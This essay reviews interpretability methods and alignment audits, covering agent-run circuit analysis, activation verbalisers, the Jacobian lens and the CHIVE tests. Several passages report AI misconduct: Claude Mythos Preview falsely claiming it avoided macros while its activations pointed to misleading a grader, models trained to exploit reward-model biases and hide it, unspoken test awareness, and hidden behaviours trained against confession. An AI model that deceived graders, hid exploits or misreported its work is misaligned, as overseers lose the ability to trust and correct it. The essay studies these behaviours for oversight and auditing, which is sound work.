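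An agent can accept a wrong mechanism if its test is inadequate. To explain the network that counts "x", one plan was to disable the averaging head and see whether the fraction changed. It would change because the network needs that head, but this doesn't show how the head works. In one description, the agent wrote that the head attends mainly to "x" positions, when it attends equally to all positions. If it attended only to the "x" in "c, x, a", it would average a single 1 and return 1 instead of ⅓. Measuring the head's attention or working through this arithmetic could have exposed the mistake.

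GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem from Claude. It planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. The agents gave arrays the wrong shape, misused the software tools, or lost track of the extra token at the start of each input. HyVE allows several attempts at the code, but GPT-5.4 still left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini.

When all three hypotheses fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so its final description can be one that its own experiment contradicted. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to a human reviewer, which is especially important here.

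When the team removed the experiments altogether, the share of tasks described correctly fell from 83 to 69 per cent with Gemini and from 75 to 65 per cent with Claude. With GPT-5.4 it fell only from 63 to 60 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiments therefore helped most when the agent was able to carry them out.

Agents don't always choose to run such experiments. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the same information on 31 networks but no set procedure. It changed something inside the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in four it never loaded the network and inferred the task from the examples. Even so, it described the tasks correctly as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model. Grading only those answers wouldn't have revealed that 16 of the 31 had no causal evidence behind them.

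Better software might prevent many of the coding failures. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a multi-agent system with a library of 32 ready-made interpretability methods and a separate verification agent. The library should reduce coding errors because the agents have less code to write, but the verifier may make the same mistakes as the other agents.

### A naturally trained model

The networks in the benchmark are tiny, with about two components per circuit on average. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on part of Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that had learned to add three numbers. They gave HyVE ten components, including four decoys that seem important under the logit lens, although removing them makes little or no difference to the answer.

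Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, although it had given the best descriptions on the benchmark. Gemini often treated a component as causing the answer because the component's output resembled the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, but a good score on artificial circuits doesn't guarantee a good score on a natural one.

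Claude did well on an attention head that would have been easy to misread. It first guessed that the head mainly carried the third number to the end of the prompt, but removing the head made no difference, which refuted the guess. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, and tested this by removing it together with two stronger heads that carry the same number. With only the two stronger heads removed, the model under study was right 41 per cent of the time, and removing the backup as well lowered this to 12 per cent. A person could have run the same experiments, but when the agent used Claude, its whole investigation of a benchmark component cost less than a dollar on average.

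These results don't show that agents can explain circuits in frontier models. The largest subject model was LLaMA-7B in the March study and Llama-3-8B in the June study. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Goodfire has studied with other methods, has about 125 times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B. Larger models can also have larger circuits. Lieberum and colleagues identified 45 important components for a single multiple-choice task in Chinchilla. If an agent at least partly misdescribed one component in five, as Claude did with Llama-3-8B, it would make such errors on about nine of those 45.

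In both studies, the researchers also gave the agent the right components to examine. Someone investigating a frontier model would first have to find those components, and the tools for doing so often miss relevant components in models that large, so the agent might write a sensible account of the wrong ones.

### Newer agents on a larger search

More recent agents have faced a harder search problem. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a concept such as "Portuguese" and asked them to find which of 131,072 features in Google's Gemma 2 9B best represents it. Each agent wrote its own test texts and could see how strongly any feature responded to them. The benchmark had 20 concepts.

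The agents were good at finding features that respond to the right texts. The best agent's features scored 93 out of 100 for telling texts that express a concept from similar texts that don't, compared with 99 for features chosen by human experts. The agents did much worse when Tan and colleagues amplified the chosen features to see whether the model would write more about the concept. The best agent's features scored 31 on this test, compared with 58 for the experts' features.

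The test's design partly explains the second result. The agents could measure activations during their search but had no tool for steering the model, so they couldn't check what a feature would do to its output. Some of the experts' features also came from public examples that people had selected for steering. Giving agents a steering tool would show how much of the gap is due to their judgement.

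The agents' own judgement caused some of the mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that agents designed sensible comparisons but often misread the measurements. Models that scored higher on an outside index of general ability tended to do better, so this may improve. But these results come from Gemma 2 9B, which is hardly larger than the subject models in the circuit studies and, like them, is far below the frontier.

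### Choosing what to investigate

Each of these tests had a well-defined question. A safety team investigating a frontier model may have only a general worry, and must decide what to look for and when the evidence is good enough. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have memorised the answers.

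One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when data given to a model that analyses tables no longer resemble the data it is used to. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and access to powerful processors.

The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

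The main problem was how the agents responded to failed experiments. The agent working on data tables tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that a model's internal signals offer no advantage for the task. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals. An interpretability agent that made the same leap could report that a model has no mechanism for deception after checking only a few likely places. For a safety team, that mistake would be much more dangerous than code that fails to run.

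More review by language models didn't solve the problem. The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which didn't accept any of them in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

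Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The researchers found no sign that the main agents hid failures or made up data to get a better review. The problem was that they drew strong conclusions from weak experiments, even though they reported those experiments honestly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Several of the study's lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. But when they gave the question about data tables to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, it made many of the same mistakes. It chose more realistic data, though, and used its whole budget in just over two days, whereas the Claude agents left more than half of theirs unused.

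## Models trained to describe another model's activations

An activation verbaliser produces only a description, and it is hard to tell whether that description came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own guess about what a model would be thinking. An agent can also misread its experiments, but a reviewer can check those experiments.

### From answering questions to describing freely

The simplest methods need no training. In Patchscopes, a researcher inserts an activation from the subject model into a separate run of the same model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and reads how the model continues it.

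For LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations. They needed questions with known answers, so they used conversations in which an instruction determines what the model will talk about. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

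*Activation oracles* extend this idea with more varied training tasks, such as reproducing the text that led up to an activation. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that an oracle could uncover a secret word from the activations of a model trained to hint at the word but never state it. Oracles improved with more training data and greater variety in that data. The method in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the oracle activations from every layer and trains it to answer questions about the user, predict text, and predict what the subject model will write.

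The non-profit Transluce is working on AI models that specialise in answering questions about other models. Its publications include *Predictive Concept Decoders* (December 2025) and *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* (August 2026).

The question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, and it confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of the questions changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, the number of layers and the way the activation enters the oracle. These changes made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

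### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder*, published in May 2026, can be trained without questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a *reconstructor* predicts the activation from the text alone. The closer the prediction is to the original activation, the higher the verbaliser's reward.

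Both models start as copies of the subject model. The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt with instructions to describe an activation, and the researchers insert that activation where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the subject model's layers up to the one under study. It reads the passages inside another fixed prompt, and a linear calculation converts its final activation into an estimate of the original activation.

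If *h* is the original activation and *R(z)* is the estimate from the text *z*, training minimises the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean h‖²)

If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

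A fresh copy of the subject model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. It then trained the verbaliser to write these lists from activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

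Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to better reconstructions and penalised it for drifting too far from its initial writing style. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. The team did this for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, usually at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without the preparatory training, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the FVE rose. The team checked the final versions for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their passages. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

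### What the descriptions revealed

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The team suspected faulty training data and used the descriptions to guide its search. It found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, which was evidence for the suspicion independent of the descriptions.

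In another test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The verbaliser was also useful during the checks on Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. The verbaliser's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, which did not appear in its written output.

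In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the team looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6 by sampling 50 random tokens from each transcript and having a language model read the descriptions of their activations. They counted a transcript as aware if any description indicated a test. The rate was 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent on ordinary conversations. It rose when the team steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it.

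These percentages depend on how many tokens the team samples. If one description in 1,200 wrongly mentioned a test, 50 descriptions per transcript would flag 4 per cent of transcripts, while 500 would flag 34 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparisons. On a blackmail test, the measure showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

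The team also tried an audit with a known answer, using a version of Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had made for an earlier study. They had trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed biases in the *reward models* that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases. According to Anthropic, agents with the verbaliser but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without the verbaliser.

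This is an advantage over the other tools, but the researchers already knew which layer to examine. They trained the verbaliser on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. A verbaliser for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor investigating an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose.

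### Invented details and borrowed habits

Verbalisers invent details. For the poem line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that the passage didn't mention. The Opus 4.6 verbaliser made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly constant during training.

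The descriptions were right more often about a text's theme than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims harmed it most, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Related false claims can therefore help the reconstructor. For instance, the name of the wrong Korean king still points it towards Korean history.

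Researchers can directly reward accurate descriptions during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows programme, used a language model as a judge to reward checkable true claims and penalise checkable false ones. A short final phase of this training made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The method also can't directly correct claims about the model's reasoning, because the judge can check only claims about the text.

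Some of the verbaliser's wording comes from its initial training on Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt for these guesses "leads the witness". It suggested topics such as genre and style, and required a comment on the end of the text. These topics keep appearing in the finished verbaliser's descriptions, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the subject model is always thinking about genre.

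This habit may also affect the measure of test awareness. One description that counted as aware identified the genre as "2024 LLM evaluation/benchmark context", and another described the text as consistent with the SWE-bench format. A model may recognise the format of a coding problem without treating the situation as a test. The team had difficulty getting its grader to distinguish the two, though the final version agreed with human judgements on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. This agreement shows that the grader classified the descriptions much as people would, but the descriptions themselves could still be false.

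### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A model computes its activations from the input text and its own weights. Anyone with the transcript already has the text, so a verbaliser is most useful when it reveals something about the model, such as a fact it has learned or a conclusion it has drawn.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that popular tests didn't show whether verbalisers convey information from activations that isn't available from the input text. The tests asked for facts such as a country's currency. A LatentQA verbaliser for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64 per cent of the time on average, as was the ordinary Llama model given only the text. For Ministral 8B, the model given only the text scored 68 per cent and the verbaliser 61 per cent. The researchers also trained a model to recover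 the input text from activations, and answering the questions from the recovered text gave similar results on most tasks. A verbaliser could therefore score well by working out what the text said and answering from general knowledge.

Li and colleagues then trained the subject model on biographies of invented people. The verbaliser hadn't seen these biographies, so it should have been able to answer questions about these people only by reading the subject model's knowledge. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact, including country and favourite food.

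| Facts the subject model learned | Llama with text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for someone with that name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled between people | 1% | 12% | 3.5% |
| Entirely made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The methods did best when they could guess from the name. If the subject model has learned that an invented Giulia Rossi comes from Norway, a verbaliser that guesses from her name will say Italy. When the facts were shuffled, the verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones the subject model had learned. Patchscopes' 12 per cent is probably partly luck, because it produces an answer for each layer and any correct one counts.

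The bottom row is a harder test than the middle one because the verbaliser had to produce made-up answers it had never seen. It could have extracted useful information from the activation but been unable to put it into words.

In a reversed version of the experiment, the verbaliser had the facts about the invented people and the subject model didn't. A faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, but the LatentQA verbaliser was right 27 per cent of the time on average, compared with 24 per cent when both models had the facts. Guessing accounts for some of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers. Still, whether the subject model had the facts seems to have made little difference.

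This problem may have helped in Anthropic's audit. The team started the verbaliser from a copy of the altered Haiku model, which had been trained on text about the fictitious Oxford study. When a description named the study, the name could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. Either source would help an auditor find out what the model was taught, but only the first would show that the model was representing the study when it added chocolate to a recipe.

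Bazzani and Mossing found better evidence that these descriptions contain information read from the activations. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to identify a blog author's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of their 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when given a few descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. A reconstruction of the text wouldn't easily explain this, since Qwen did worse with the real text. The activations seem to contain information that Qwen doesn't use when asked for it.

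The same study had weaker results on explaining why a model does something. The researchers showed Qwen a multiple-choice question with a wrong answer marked, then removed the mark to see whether it had caused a mistake. A judge tried to tell from a description of the activation whether the mark had influenced Qwen. After the first 100 training steps, neither more training nor a better design improved the judge's accuracy. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the mark. In the CHIVE test, several activation-based tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changes to a prompt would alter behaviour.

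### Identifying an activation is not describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training reward doesn't measure whether the text correctly describes what an activation does. A good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. His model's descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

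Training can also improve reconstruction while the descriptions lose useful content. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, every test score rose during the first 100 steps. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer then fell while reconstruction kept improving. A developer who stops training when reconstruction is best may therefore get a less useful verbaliser.

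Anthropic's strongest reply is that editing a description can change the model's behaviour. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a similar test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model choose odd numbers more often.

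These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the verbaliser's original description was true. A person could write "even numbers are rewarded" without seeing any activation, change "rewarded" to "penalised", and might get an equally effective steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their vector with a random one, but comparing it with one made from human guesses would be more informative.

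Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to the evidence on test awareness. They argue that steering and more realistic prompts would affect an activation that represents an artificial-looking prompt in much the same way as they would affect a belief that the situation is a test.

### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* produces a ranked list of words, which avoids invented sentences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced it on 6 July 2026, and the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains the calculation.

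Suppose a researcher slightly changes an activation *h* at token *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the model's final activations at that token and later ones. A table of numbers called a *Jacobian* records how much each final activation changes for a small change in each number in *h*. Anthropic's researchers average these tables over many tokens and 1,000 prompts, which gives one table for each layer:

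J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ at or after t

They then multiply any activation from that layer by *J* and use the model's own output table, *W*, to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. In a toy example without these two steps, multiplying a *J* with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) by an activation of (2, 1) gives (2, 2). If the output table has (1, 1) for "basketball", (1, 0.5) for "Chicago" and (−1, 0) for "snail", the scores are 4, 3 and −2, so "basketball" ranks first.

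The averaging picks out words the model is generally more likely to output when an activation is present, rather than words that matter only in one context. The method also counts effects on later tokens, unlike the older logit lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, shows why this is useful with the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" when it reads "Michael Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

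Given the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted, while the lens listed "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". In some safety tests, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional".

Because *J* is the same for every input, the lens always gives the same list for the same activation, and it doesn't add an explanation connecting the words. But somebody still has to interpret the list. "Fake" might appear because the model represents the situation as a test, or because the text is about a forged painting. The reader also chooses which layers, tokens and words to examine. For a 60-layer model and a 1,000-token transcript, the lens produces 60,000 lists, and someone looking for signs of deception will probably find a suspicious word somewhere. If a language model interprets the lists instead, it can introduce the same kinds of error as an explainer that labels features.

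The lens also misses concepts that need more than one token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The reviewer expects both missed concepts and false positives, though he finds the evidence that the lens reveals real intermediate steps convincing. For example, when a model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", replacing the "France" direction in the middle layers changes the answer more than replacing the "Paris" direction. That would be surprising if "France" were only a by-product of the answer.

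Smaller tests by outsiders have been less favourable. A commenter on the review used the lens to detect when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts, too small a lead to meet the commenter's pre-set standard. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested. However, the author calculated the lens from at most 150 text sequences instead of about 1,000, and GPT-2 may be too small to hold the intermediate concepts the lens looks for.

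Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens. Some tokens contribute very noisy Jacobians to the average. The new method groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor results. It also changes how the Jacobians are calculated and filters out spurious words.

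The J++ lens is still one fixed table per layer, so it produces the same kind of output as the original lens, and that output still has to be interpreted. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the original, but they describe the work as preliminary.

### Which methods have reached frontier models

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used them during Opus 4.8's training and found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. The published Jacobian lens results are for Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5, and the public demonstration of the J++ lens uses Qwen3.6-27B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained experimental activation oracles for Opus 4.6, and the title of Transluce's August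 publication refers to trillion-parameter models.

The amount of text a verbaliser must generate limits how much of a frontier model's work it can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over several tokens before describing them. Averaging over windows of 64 tokens would reduce the description to about 78,000 tokens. Averaging worked well for detecting invented information, which the model represented throughout a passage, but it made a secret word harder to find because the word showed up mainly at the start of the response. The Jacobian lens takes much less computation, since after the initial calculation it needs only simple arithmetic for each activation.

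The best tests of whether a verbaliser is reading activations or guessing have used models with about 8 billion parameters, and some of these tests won't work on larger models. For example, Opus 4.8 can identify an essay writer's native language from the text much more accurately than Qwen3-8B can, which leaves less room for a verbaliser to add information from the activations.

A test with invented facts would avoid this problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a natural language autoencoder reconstructs activations nearly as well after the subject model is lightly trained further. A developer could therefore train a copy of a frontier model on facts about invented people, then use the existing verbaliser, which was not trained on those facts, to describe the copy's activations. If the prompt gave only the people's names and the descriptions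 included the facts, the facts would have to have come from the activations.

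## Whether assisted interpretability predicts behaviour better than reading the transcript

A description of an activation can help someone predict what a model will do even if parts of it are wrong, and an accurate description can be useless if it only repeats what the transcript shows. Researchers can test whether an interpretability tool improves predictions by giving one investigator the tool and the transcript, giving another only the transcript, and comparing their predictions. The difference measures the combined value of the tool and the language model that uses it, including the effect of errors from either.

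In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on more than a thousand questions about each of two subject models. They built a program, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), that finds odd things language models do in ordinary use and runs experiments to determine what causes them. All four had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want these tools to fail.

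### How CHIVE establishes a cause

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two numbers, named "max" and "min". It picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, then adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said between 2 and 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

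When CHIVE renamed the two numbers "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. In another edit, Gemma saw the function without the rest of the script and was wrong 93 per cent of the time, so the rest of the script wasn't causing the mistake. With the names "upper" and "lower", it was wrong 57 per cent of the time. Gemma evidently relied on what the names suggest instead of working through the arithmetic.

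To find such cases, CHIVE runs the subject model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 per cent of the time. For each case it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and this question stays fixed for the rest of the investigation. Opus then edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a different Claude model answers the question for each one. An investigation usually takes 10 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1.90.

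Karvonen and colleagues take their ground truth only from the measured effects of the edits, not from the explanation Opus also writes for each behaviour. They turn these effects into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard anything in between, because 30 responses give only a rough measurement. If an edit's true effect were 30 points, the measured change would reach 50 no more than about one time in twenty.

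The false claims are plausible, since each comes from a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing. The researchers also removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second agent couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### No gain over the transcript

Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, without being able to run the edit. In one condition it had only the transcript and the claim. In the others it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the subject model's activations:

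- An activation oracle answered a question about a chosen stretch of the transcript.
- A natural language autoencoder described the activations at up to 32 chosen tokens per request.
- A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their model-written labels.

The score is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the results for Gemma, including those of two predictors from other developers.

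| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini much worse. Karvonen's team varied the number of requests and tokens per request, but the best setting raised Opus's score by only 0.004, well within the range of chance. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success. The tools were no more useful for Qwen3-8B, or for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering.

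The test excludes steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model would be running something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. The negative result therefore applies to tools that only read activations, including most methods that depend on a language model to describe them.

### Where the tools helped and where they misled

The predictor did use the tools' output. In the randomNum case, the verbaliser described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". The function does not do this, so the description suggested that Gemma had relied on the names, which helped the predictor expect that renaming them would matter.

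The verbaliser also helped when its descriptions left something out. A user had asked for a small model to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit required the chatbot to answer questions in natural language. None of the descriptions indicated that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't. The predictor concluded that the edit would not change the recommendation. It lowered its probability of a change from 50 to 25 per cent, and the recommendation stayed the same.

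In another case the descriptions were misleading. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. The predictor therefore lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter from 56 to 32 per cent. In fact, changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

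Sometimes the descriptions missed the cause. Gemma was asked to write an introduction to a video titled "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Changing "Crew" to "Fans" in the title removed the charity work from the story. The verbaliser's description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and the predictor became more confident that the edit would have no effect.

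In these cases, the descriptions usually mention both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connect the two. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check the verbaliser's output for 479 true claims, and it found a direct statement that one caused the other for only three. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. But the transcript contained nearly the same information, and adding the hints to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001.

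When the predictor found no sign of a causal link, it tended to conclude that there wasn't one. With the verbaliser, Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones. But excessive caution can't fully explain the negative result, because the score depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims. Lowering every probability by the same amount would leave the score unchanged, and useful information from the tool could still have raised it.

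### Guessing the cause without a tool

Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses rather than choosing between them, but CHIVE tests only how well they help with choosing. Karvonen and colleagues therefore re-examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a verbaliser to explain odd behaviour, including the Russian replies to English messages. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which were too old to have learned the answers from the published paper. In every case, the cause found with the verbaliser was among the model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

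This comparison is somewhat unfair to the verbaliser. The researchers already knew each cause when they wrote the descriptions, so they could have unintentionally emphasised the details that mattered. Someone with three plausible guesses also still has to find out which is right. But if language models can usually guess the right hypothesis in a few tries, choosing between hypotheses is a more valuable skill than generating them, and CHIVE found no benefit in choosing.

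Past experiments were more useful than activations for predicting behaviour. Karvonen's team trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and it then predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. When the team trained both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, so Qwen had no detectable advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

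### Audits with a planted answer

The best evidence that internal tools help comes from audits in which researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to find it. The researchers know what they planted, so they can check whether the investigators succeeded, but it is harder to tell how much the internal tools contributed.

Three of four human teams succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the hidden-goal experiment described earlier, but some of them used the training data, so the result doesn't isolate what they learned from the model's internals. Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents that automate parts of this work. One found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations at once. This is good evidence for automated auditing, but holding conversations doesn't require access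 to activations.

The audit of an altered Claude Haiku 3.5, described in the previous section, gives a cleaner comparison. Agents with a verbaliser succeeded more than four times as often as those without one, so the internal evidence helped.

To test how far such results generalise, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method based on examples of answers that reveal nothing or a harsher one that also penalised confessions.

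An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. When it could only chat with the model, its guesses included a correct one in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The table shows the average change in this rate, in percentage points, when the agent also had one of five internal tools.

| How the behaviour was planted | Milder training against confession | Harsher training against confession |
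|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
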